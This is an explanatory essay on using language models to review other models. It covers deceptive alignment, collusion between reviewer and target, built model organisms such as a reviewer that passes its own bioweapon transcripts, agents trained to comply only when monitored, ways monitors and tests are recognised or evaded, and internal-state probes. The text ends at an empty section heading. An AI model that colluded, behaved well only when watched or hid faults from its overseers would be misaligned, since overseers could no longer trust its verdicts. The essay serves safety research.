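# Can one language model be trusted to check another? Deceptive alignment in reviewing models and the case for monitoring internal states

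## How one language model checks another

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Many language models now also run commands, edit files and call other software. They produce more work than people have time to review, so developers often use a second language model to check the first.

Suppose an online shop sometimes refunds the wrong amount. An engineer asks a coding assistant, a language model with access to the shop's code, to fix the function that computes refunds. The assistant edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change with a short description. A second model reads the submission and approves or rejects it. If it approves, the change may go live without any person having read it. The assistant is the target model, meaning the model being checked, and the second model is the reviewer, also called a judge, monitor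 or overseer.

Many companies already work roughly this way. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations have clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figures are a rough guide at best. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub's assistant Copilot can now approve code changes as well as comment on them. In November 2026 Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents, which *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes as an attempt to shorten the queue of changes waiting for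 review.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes the largest documented case, a system called RADAR that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. A language model does only part of this work. Fixed rules first screen out ineligible changes, a separate statistical model scores the risk of the rest, and automatic checks follow the language model's review. Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the language model's verdicts.

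### What the reviewer sees and where developers use it

Developers can show a reviewer three kinds of material. The first is the answer, which in the refund case is the changed code and its description. The second is the record of actions, which lists the files the assistant opened, the commands it ran and the results. The third is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The assistant might have written there that a general repair looks hard and that making the function return whatever number the test expects would be quicker.

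An action-only reviewer sees a model's answers and actions but not its chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that reviewers with access to the chain of thought outperform action-only reviewers in practical settings, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. OpenAI also expects the chain of thought to help explain why a model took an action, which may be unclear from the action alone. But the model under review writes its own chain of thought, and if it plans a theft without writing about it, the reviewer can examine only its code and commands.

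A reviewer can check an assistant during training, before release and after release, and a wrong verdict has different consequences at each stage. During training, the reviewer's verdict can serve as a reward. The assistant attempts thousands of repairs, the reviewer scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to produce more of what scored well. A reviewer that passes bad repairs therefore trains the assistant to write them. Before release, developers have the reviewer grade the assistant's results on a fixed series of tasks, and a wrong verdict can lead them to release a model they should have held back. After release, the reviewer monitors the assistant's work and can block an action or call in a person. A wrong verdict at this stage lets an individual harmful action through. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use model-based monitors at all three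 stages, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), published by the evaluation group METR.

By the end of 2026, using one language model to check another had become the usual way to oversee agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable models, known as frontier models, before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning text, alongside conventional security and network monitoring. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also calls the practice common. It reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster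 than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

The dependence goes further inside the AI companies. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test six claims about monitoring, including the claim that the monitors deserve trust.

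### Deceptive alignment

The most serious doubt about trusting one language model to check another is that the reviewer may be able to judge well but have a reason not to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named this possibility *deceptive alignment* and gave it its standard definition. Developers choose a measure of success, the *base objective*, and training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs score well on that measure. The resulting network may itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on some objective represented inside the network. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. An objective in this sense is part of a computation and does not imply feeling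 or awareness.

The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training, not one that anyone wrote down, so it can differ from the base objective. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to head for doors or for red things. Its training scores will be the same either way, but the two objectives will lead it to different places in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. A model is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective matches the base objective on past training data but not across other situations.

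Deceptive alignment is a special case of pseudo-alignment. By the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, a deceptively aligned model is pseudo-aligned and has enough information about the base objective to look fitter to the training procedure than it is. The agent that heads for red things has no such information and hides nothing. A deceptively aligned model represents what its training rewards and delivers it as a means to some other end, because a poor score would lead the training procedure to change its objective. The paper gives three conditions, all of them necessary:

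- The model has an objective that extends beyond the next adjustment of its parameters, so that it stands to lose something by being changed.
- The model can represent the fact that training selects it for a particular base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- The model expects the threat of modification to end at some point, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

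A small calculation in the paper shows how behaving well during training can help a system achieve a different objective of its own. A robot moves on a grid for five rounds. The trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The trainers can modify it after each of the first two rounds, but not later. If it goes to B in the first round, they change its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, they leave its objective unchanged, and it reaches B in the remaining three. A robot that knows these rules and maximises its visits to B will therefore go to A during training and to B afterwards.

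The same reasoning applies to the model that reviews the refund code. Its developers train and test it on changes whose faults they already know. A deceptively aligned reviewer would reject every faulty change while it expected a wrong verdict to have consequences for it, but could approve a faulty change once it no longer expected any. Hubinger and colleagues saw a related regress, though they were not writing about language models that review each other. One remedy they considered was a training procedure that inspects a model's internal workings. They noted that it might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them, and that training the inspector could produce the "same problem at this second layer". They described their work as speculative.

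### Four reasons for a wrong verdict

Reviewers also make mistakes for ordinary reasons, which are easy to confuse with deceptive alignment. Suppose the assistant's change repairs the refund function but also contains a backdoor, and the reviewer approves the change. The backdoor gives a refund to anyone who enters a certain code, even if they never placed an order.

The backdoor depends on how three files work together, and the reviewer may have been too weak to follow the connection. A more capable model would have caught the backdoor.

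A reviewing model can also miss a problem because the assistant fooled it. For example, the assistant may describe a suspicious line of code as an emergency route that the support staff asked for, and the reviewer may accept the story. The Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, demonstrated this kind of failure in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). The team produced a model that solves a simple programming problem by hardcoding, which means writing the expected result of the one available test directly into the program. The model then gives a dubious argument for not providing a general solution. A small reviewing model, Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, accepted the result even when the researchers explicitly warned it about hardcoding. The demonstration doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the weak reviewer and how much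 to the persuasive text.

Another explanation is bias, where the reviewer gives weight to something that has no bearing on whether the code is safe. It may favour neat layout and long comments, for example, because these usually accompanied good code in its training data. This kind of bias works the same way in tests as in live use, so a tester can measure it by changing only the code's layout and comparing the reviewer's verdicts.

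In the remaining case, the reviewer is deceptively aligned. It detects the backdoor and would have rejected the change in a test, but it approves the change now because a working backdoor serves one of the reviewer's own aims. Deliberately passing a target's misconduct for such a reason is called collusion.

Only a deceptively aligned reviewer gives a false verdict to further a goal it is pursuing, and that changes what a developer can do about it. For the other failures, a developer can replace a weak reviewer with a stronger one, withhold the assistant's description from a reviewer that believes it too readily, or correct for a measured bias. A stronger reviewer does not fix deceptive alignment and may make it more likely, since a model needs some ability to represent its own training before it can be deceptively aligned. Test results are also less useful, because a sound reviewer and a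 deceptively aligned one would both score high on known backdoors.

The FAR.AI team also built an imitation of this case. Their model gives accurate safety verdicts on nearly every transcript it reads, but it always declares its own transcripts safe when they show it helping to develop biological weapons. The transcripts don't have author labels, so the model identifies its own work from the text alone. A routine test would be unlikely to include the kind of transcript on which this reviewer fails. The researchers built in this behaviour deliberately, so their result shows that a reviewer can have such a gap, but it is not evidence that ordinary training would produce one or that the model has any aim in colluding.

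### Activations, model organisms and the measures of detection

The reviewer reads only text and records of actions. The proposed alternative, internal-state monitoring, judges what a model is doing from its *activations* rather than from its text alone. Activations are long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it processes text, and that later layers use to produce the next piece of text. Anyone who runs the model can record them. Some authors call this white-box monitoring, and call review from the outside black-box monitoring. The simplest tool for it is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property, such as lying, from the activations. Lying here means stating something the model believes to be false. The assistant is lying if it describes the backdoor as a feature for support staff, but not if it honestly miscalculates a refund.

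Researchers seldom have naturally deceptive models to practise on, so they build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, to test whether a detection method finds it. FAR.AI's colluding reviewer is one example. The same team made another that always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions and convincingly denies the habit unless the questioner supplies a password. Its denials are therefore no use to a reviewer that questions it. Researchers know what a detection method should find in a model organism, but a flaw they trained into it may look different inside the network from one that arose on its own.

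Researchers need common measures to compare a probe with a reviewer. For example, a detector might check 1,000 code changes, 20 of which contain a backdoor, and flag 16 of those 20 along with 49 of the 980 harmless changes.

*Recall* is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Because backdoors are rare, even a 5% false-positive rate means that only 16 of the 65 flags are genuine, so a person who follows them up will find nothing wrong about three times out of four.

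Plain accuracy is misleading for the same reason. This detector is right on 94.7% of the changes, while a useless one that approves everything is right on 98%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on bad cases and the accuracy on good cases. This detector gets 0.875, the average of 0.80 and 0.95. The one that approves everything gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

Many detectors give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the user decides how high a score must be to raise an alarm. *AUROC* measures the quality of the scores without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many bad cases when false alarms must be rare. Suppose half of the bad cases score above every good case, and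 the other half score above only 90% of the good cases. The AUROC is 95%, but a user who accepts false alarms on at most 1% of good cases will catch only half of the bad ones.

All of these measures require cases whose true status is already known. If a reviewer behaves differently when it is being tested, the measures describe only how it performs on those cases.

### The argument for monitoring internal states

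The case against the reviewer and the case for the probe together form one argument. The FAR.AI team make most of it in their essay. Set out in full, and in its strongest form, it has six premises:

1. A reviewer capable enough to judge a capable target could itself be deceptively aligned, and tests of its verdicts would not reveal this.
2. A deceptively aligned reviewer would pass the target's misconduct in the cases that matter most.
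3. A reviewer weak enough for developers to trust would miss the misconduct of a more capable target, or the target would fool it.
4. A target that deceives must carry a sign of the deception in its activations.
5. A probe can read that sign accurately, including in situations unlike those it learned from and after further training of the target.
6. A probe has no aims, so it cannot collude with the target.

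The conclusion is that developers should check targets by monitoring their internal states instead of by asking another language model.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that developers must choose between strong reviewers that are hard to trust and trusted reviewers that may be too weak. They can avoid this choice if they find a reviewer that is strong enough for the task and whose failures are unrelated to the target's. Premise 4 depends on a deceptive model keeping track internally of the truth it is hiding, which is what the FAR.AI team expect a probe to find. A model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, but it would probably need to track the truth to lie only when it will escape detection, or to invent a plausible excuse for a suspicious line of code. Premise 5 matters in practice because a probe that cannot collude is of little use if it also cannot detect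 deception. The team regard the performance of probes on unfamiliar kinds of input as an open question.

Their own conclusion is more modest. They think reviewing models are structurally limited and internal methods are neglected, but they would use both, partly because probes currently take very little compute.

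## How a reviewer could come to be deceptively aligned

A reviewer goes through the same kind of training as the model it checks, and sometimes the two are copies of one model with different instructions. Both learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by reward. A procedure called the grader scores their attempts. Any reason to worry that the coding assistant picked up an aim of its own in training is also a reason to worry about the reviewer.

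To train a reviewer for the refund code, developers give it code changes whose faults they know and reward it for the right verdict, whatever led to it. One reviewer might reject a backdoor because it aims at safe code, another because it aims at a high score, and a third because a low score would get it retrained before it could pursue a different goal. All three give the same verdicts on graded cases, so the reward does not favour the one that aims at safe code. If a reviewer can also tell graded cases from real ones, it can give correct verdicts while developers are checking and incorrect ones later.

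### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judging models already reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared the models' reasons with those people gave for the same decisions, and found less than 40% consistency for even the strongest models. *R-Align* (2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for a right choice that a model justifies with unsound reasoning.

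*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls this mismatch deceptive alignment, using the term much more loosely than Hubinger and colleagues do. A judge that prefers the better of two answers because it is longer isn't planning anything. The results therefore support only the premise that grading a judge's verdicts doesn't show the reasons behind them. Grading the reasons as well did improve the judges, but it takes careful human annotation, and a deceptive reviewer could write good reasons just to appear trustworthy.

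A model's aims are harder to measure than its stated reasons, because different aims can produce the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got round this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run without safety training, and trained two versions of each on synthetic documents. One version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both versions then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise.

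As training went on, the model's honesty depended more on what it had learned the grader rewards. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%.

A model can want a high score for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and only the second is deceptive alignment. The measure that Højmark and colleagues use covers both motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* includes the personal opinion that the correct reading of late o3 is "we can't tell what it is", rather than the common one that it merely sought reward on the task at hand.

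There may be other candidates. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a family of motives that training could favour, such as seeking reward over a whole training episode or seeking the return on each single action, and treats reward-seeking as just one of them. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely, because a habit of working out what scores well is useful in every environment. If that holds outside the toy model, it is a problem for reviewers, which have to judge many kinds of material. A reviewer that seeks only its grader's approval is a risk even though it has no plan to betray anyone, because when no grader is present, nothing ties its verdicts to what the developers intended.

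### Behaving well only when watched

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tested whether RL can strengthen a model's habit of complying only when observed. They studied agents rather than reviewers, but the training problem is the same. They started with the open model Kimi K2.6 and gave it four traits: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, a readiness to act on probabilities instead of worst cases, and knowledge of how oversight works. No training example showed the model behaving differently when watched.

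They then ran RL in three simulated jobs, each with a company rule that makes the model serve some users badly. In one, a sales agent has to push every customer towards the paid plan, including those who need only the free one. A file in the agent's workspace shows whether anyone is monitoring the session, and during training someone always was. A model that obeyed the rule only when watched would therefore have earned the same reward as one that always obeyed it.

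RL widened the gap between the model's compliance when monitored and when unmonitored from 10 to 95 percentage points in the sales job, from 1 to 61 in a programming job, and from 18 to 43 in a job that required the model to withhold answers on sensitive topics. After RL, the model tied its compliance to oversight in its chain of thought in 92–100% of monitored episodes, compared with 2–26% before. In one sales session before RL, the model had already reasoned that if it broke the rule and the company withdrew it, all its future customers would lose its help. After RL, the model also complied more when monitored in jobs it had not trained on, and it responded the same way to other signs of a monitor, including a single plain sentence in its instructions. A developer who looked only at monitored sales sessions would have thought the model had learned the rule.

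But the team chose the traits so that this behaviour would follow from them, and chose task wordings that brought it out. After the same RL, a control model without the traits showed no such gap in two of the three jobs, and plain rule-following explained the gap in the third. The method worked fully on one other model, partly on another and not at all on the Nemotron family. RL also did not make the model scheme more on an independent test in which it was threatened with replacement. The experiment is good evidence that RL can amplify a small tendency to behave well only when watched, but it assumes that the tendency already exists.

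Mitrani Hadida and colleagues argue that ordinary training could plausibly supply each trait, and some other work suggests the same. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic in which documents that discuss a model's tendency to cheat its grader, without demonstrating it, can raise or lower that tendency. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models in controlled environments learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in test-like situations, and that in some cases their normal performance score held steady or rose as the shortcut spread.

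### What a thousand passed tests prove

Suppose a developer tests a reviewer on 1,000 changes with known faults, and it judges every one correctly. Call a reviewer selective if it would give false verdicts in some real cases while trying to pass its tests. Let *q* be the probability that a selective reviewer fails any one test. For simplicity, assume that a sound reviewer never fails and that a selective reviewer's failures are independent. A selective reviewer then passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a reviewer that passed them all is selective are the prior odds multiplied by (1 − *q*)^*n*.

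The table shows how 1,000 passed tests change the estimate of a developer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the reviewer was selective.

| Chance *q* that a selective reviewer fails a test | Factor on the odds | Chance that it is selective, after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00004 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | about 4% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% |

The answer depends almost entirely on *q*, which the developer can't learn from a perfect score. The tests all but rule out a deceiver that gives itself away once in a hundred cases. If it slips once in a thousand, the developer needs about 3,000 tests to cut the odds of deception by a factor of twenty, and if it slips once in ten thousand, about 30,000. No number of tests helps if the reviewer recognises every one.

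The simplifying assumptions mostly make the tests look more informative than they are. Real reviewers make honest mistakes, so the tests can distinguish a selective reviewer from a sound one only by how much more often the selective one fails. If both fail equally often, the results don't change the odds that the reviewer is selective. It is also doubtful that the tests are independent. If all 1,000 share a format that real changes lack, a reviewer that recognises one will probably recognise them all, and the developer will have learned little more than from a single test.

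Developers can raise *q* by making tests hard to recognise. For example, they could plant backdoors in the live queue and remove them before the code is deployed. A reviewer that cannot tell planted backdoors from real ones has to reject both or risk being caught. This is probably the best that testing can do, and it should work well against a reviewer inclined to pass backdoors in general. It works badly against one that waits for a rare cue the testers don't think to imitate. The colluding model built by the FAR.AI team misjudged only its own transcripts about biological weapons, so it could pass any number of tests that used planted refund bugs. Models also sometimes recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues give a hand-picked example in which gpt-5.5 took a conflict between user and grader for a test and chose its answer accordingly.

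### Saying what a person would believe

A reviewer can pass every test and still fail in use without any hidden aim. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage still looks fine. The predictor must contain information about the tampering, or it could not predict the resulting footage. To extract this information, the developers add a second output, the *reporter*, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

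Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the footage. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. After a clever theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is there. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces their mistakes.

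The same can happen with the refund code. A person reads the change whose backdoor is spread over three files, sees nothing wrong and labels it safe. A reviewer that finds the backdoor and rejects the change then loses reward. Over many cases like this, training pushes the reviewer towards predicting the labeller's verdict, which makes it useless for catching faults that people cannot find themselves. Such a reviewer needs no long-term plan and no ability to recognise tests. It does as well as a sound reviewer on tests whose answers people worked out by reading the code, so passing those tests leaves the odds in the calculation above unchanged.

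*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves theorems about this problem. It uses the term *evaluation simulator* because the evaluator may be another model instead of a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn, then every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour any robustly capable model over another *may* produce an evaluation simulator. This result proves that the risk exists but does not give its probability. Actual training methods do favour some solutions over others, and nobody knows in detail which.

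One proposed remedy, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, on the theory that a simulator's answers vary less than the truth does. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a story consistent with the footage. Its answers would vary without being more truthful. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it the quality of each, and then asking it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Nobody can grade answers at the ideal level, so the method relies on the model to extend the pattern correctly.

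Planted faults help more with this problem than with a deceptively aligned reviewer. Whoever plants a backdoor knows it is there, so they can label it correctly even if no reader, real or simulated, would find it. This works for any fault that people can think of planting.

### Reviewing the reviewer

If developers doubt the reviewer, they can have another model review its verdicts. But they have the same reasons to doubt the second model, because it was trained in a similar way and its graders also see only verdicts. Adding a third reviewer doesn't solve the problem. Eventually developers have to rely on something they can trust for a reason other than another model's approval, such as a person, a set of cases with known answers, a model too weak to scheme, or a detector that has no goals.

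In practice, people usually do the final check. When AI companies monitor their internal agents, human reviewers examine what the monitors flag, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. This corrects false alarms but not false all-clears, because nobody examines a transcript that the monitor has passed. The company could have people read a random sample of passed transcripts, but, as with tests, the sample would probably miss rare sabotage. If one passed transcript in 10,000 hides sabotage, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. The people reading the sample would also have to recognise sabotage, and the company uses a monitor partly because they often can't.

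Because of this regress, we cannot establish the first reviewer's honesty by adding more models that are open to the same doubt. Several reviewers with unrelated faults will still catch more problems than one would, though reviewers from the same training may well share their faults.

### How likely is deceptive alignment?

A deceptively aligned reviewer is possible, and tests might miss it. Researchers still disagree about how likely training is to produce one, and their published estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

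In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human, that understands its own situation and has trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25% that such a model performs well in training substantially as a way of getting power later, for itself or for other AI systems, and calls this behavior *scheming*. The number is a gut estimate, by Carlsmith's own description, and is not an estimate for any reviewer now in use.

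Carlsmith's prerequisites for scheming are close to the three conditions of Hubinger and colleagues. The model must understand its training, have a long-term aim, and expect good scores now to serve that aim. Carlsmith defines "long-term" more exactly, as reaching beyond the *episode*, the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the model to optimise. He thinks that advanced models doing real work will probably understand their situation, but is much less sure that they will meet the other two prerequisites.

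The strategy might not work for the model. Training keeps adjusting the network while the model pretends to be aligned, so the aim it is protecting may not survive. Carlsmith compares this to a person who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps altering their brain to make them stack better. The person may end up caring mostly about bricks. The benefit may also arrive too late, since a model too weak to escape human control would depend on some later model sharing its aims. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which may reduce the model's reward. And before a model understands its situation, training penalises a long-term aim whenever that aim leads it to give up immediate reward.

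The *counting argument*, by contrast, gives a reason to expect scheming. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific aim to score well, while a schemer can have almost any long-term aim, because scoring well for now serves nearly all of them. So there are more ways to be a high-scoring schemer, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith does not accept this strict version. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the numbers are a poor guide to where he ate. Carlsmith does give weight to a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously unless we can explain why training avoids them.

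Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They apply the same reasoning to *overfitting*, where a network memorises its training examples and gets everything else wrong. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. Almost every function that fits those sums gives wrong answers on the roughly hundred million others, so a counting argument predicts that the network will not learn to add, but it does. Researchers can deliberately find networks that fail in this way, often close to the good ones, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible outcomes is not a way to tell what training will select. They also doubt that AI systems have a separate inner goal of the kind the argument counts, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or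 less.

The parody defeats a bare count of functions. Defenders of the counting argument replied that functions should not be counted equally. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks generalise, and one can still ask which *aims* such a count favours. The answer depends on what is simple for a neural network, and there is little evidence about that. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a classic puzzle to show how much the result can depend on the way one counts. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on how one picks the chord. The paper argues that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training actually works.

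The parody also omits a difference between overfitting and scheming. A network that has memorised its sums visibly fails on new ones, whereas a deceptively aligned reviewer gives correct verdicts on new test changes as well as old ones. The success of neural networks on fresh test data is therefore weak evidence against deceptive alignment. A game-playing agent discussed in the same exchange was trained on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, and it learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, because in those episodes running right and reaching the coin earned different rewards. Developers have no equivalent fix for a reviewer that behaves well in every episode it believes they are grading.

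Belrose and Pope have another argument that does address this. A schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue, but networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little. The agents of Mitrani Hadida and colleagues are a partial counterexample. After at most 20 steps of RL, they switched between obeying and ignoring a sales rule depending on the contents of one small file. Their cue was explicit and they already had the traits they needed, so the bias may still protect models that have to infer whether they are being watched. But it was not strong enough to prevent the switching. Given all this, 0.1% looks overconfident, and 25% is a guess about a kind of model that few reviewers yet resemble.

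### Does a reviewer have anything to gain?

Most of this debate concerns agents that have long tasks and freedom in how they carry them out. A reviewer reads one code change, gives a verdict and starts afresh on the next. It may have no memory of earlier cases and no tools. It also seems to have very little to gain from deceit, since approving a bad refund function will rarely benefit it.

Parts of Carlsmith's analysis support the objection. Long-term aims are more likely in models trained on long tasks, and training on shorter ones may be a fairly simple way to reduce the risk. Carlsmith also thinks that much useful safety work does not require a model to optimise over long periods, and reviewing code is plausibly work of this kind.

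However, the objection concerns the reviewer's job, whereas a model's aims come from its training. Developers often build monitors from their own general-purpose models, which have been trained with RL on long agentic tasks. Giving such a model a short job does not remove an aim it already has, but it does limit how the model can act on that aim. A reviewer with no memory would have to recognise a useful backdoor and decide to let it through within a single reading. That is harder than scheming over weeks, but one approval may be enough if the code change affects the system that monitors or trains later models.

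A reviewer's judgements can also be less separate than they look. Carlsmith warns that training may push a model to optimise over a longer period than what developers call an episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy of a model might take up an ambitious long-term goal while in use and pass it to other copies through persistent memory or shared context. Such a goal has little opportunity to spread if the reviewer starts each case from a blank state, but more if it keeps a file of lessons from past reviews.

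The objection is strongest for a reviewer that developers train from the start only on short judgements and run without memory. Such a reviewer would have had little chance to develop long-term aims. But it would also have missed most of the training that makes current models good at following what a capable agent is doing, so developers would be giving up skill to gain trustworthiness.

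## Whether the reviewer and the target would fail together

A reviewer is useful only if it catches faults that the target let through. In the refund example, the coding assistant checks its own change before submitting it, and the reviewer checks the change afterwards. Suppose each of them misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of faults (10% of 10%).

Their misses may coincide more often than that. Let *p* be the share of faults that each of them misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Then:

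P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. So 5.5% of faults get past both checks, compared with 1% if the checks failed independently.

| Correlation *ρ* | Faults that both miss | Share of the assistant's missed faults that the reviewer also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
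| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters most to a developer, because the reviewer can only help with faults that the assistant left in. At a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that catches 90% of faults in general catches only 45% of those the assistant leaves in. A test on faults planted by people would measure the 90% rate and so overstate how much the reviewer helps.

The reviewer may miss a fault in the target's work because both models learned the same mistaken belief. It may also rate the work too kindly when it treats the work as its own. Or it may recognise the fault and deliberately approve the work, which is collusion. Only collusion requires the reviewer to have an aim of its own, so the remedies differ.

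### Shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes, and whether this affects the verdicts they give on each other. They built on an older measure called error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong (*c*_obs), and compares it with the share one would expect by chance given their accuracies (*c*_exp):

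*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

The correction for chance matters because two good models agree most of the time by chance alone. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. When the two models have the same accuracy, *k* equals the correlation *ρ* in the calculation above. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Their version also uses the probabilities a model gives to each answer, not just its first choice.

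They then gave 39 models 8,707 hard exam questions in two forms. The multiple-choice form showed how accurate each model was and how much its mistakes overlapped with those of the judges. In the other form, the models answered in free text, and nine judging models marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which comes from another developer. On the multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model had been right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

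All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, since an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge, but with accuracy held constant the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. The analogy may be misleading, because a judge without an answer key has only its own beliefs to go on. If it shares a wrong belief with the model it is marking, it will mark the wrong answer as right, which would produce at least part of the pattern without any favouritism.

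The same paper's results suggest that using a reviewer from a different developer will help less as models improve. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Using a different network architecture did not seem to be enough to make the mistakes diverse again.

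These results come from exam questions and from models available by early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how large the correlation is in code review today. They may also overstate the problem, because checking work is often easier than producing it. A reviewer that would have written the same bug may still notice it when tracing what the code does. Goel and colleagues accept that this gap exists but expect similarity to keep mattering. A later test from 2025, cited in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that judges favoured models of their own family as well as their own outputs.

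### Leniency towards its own work

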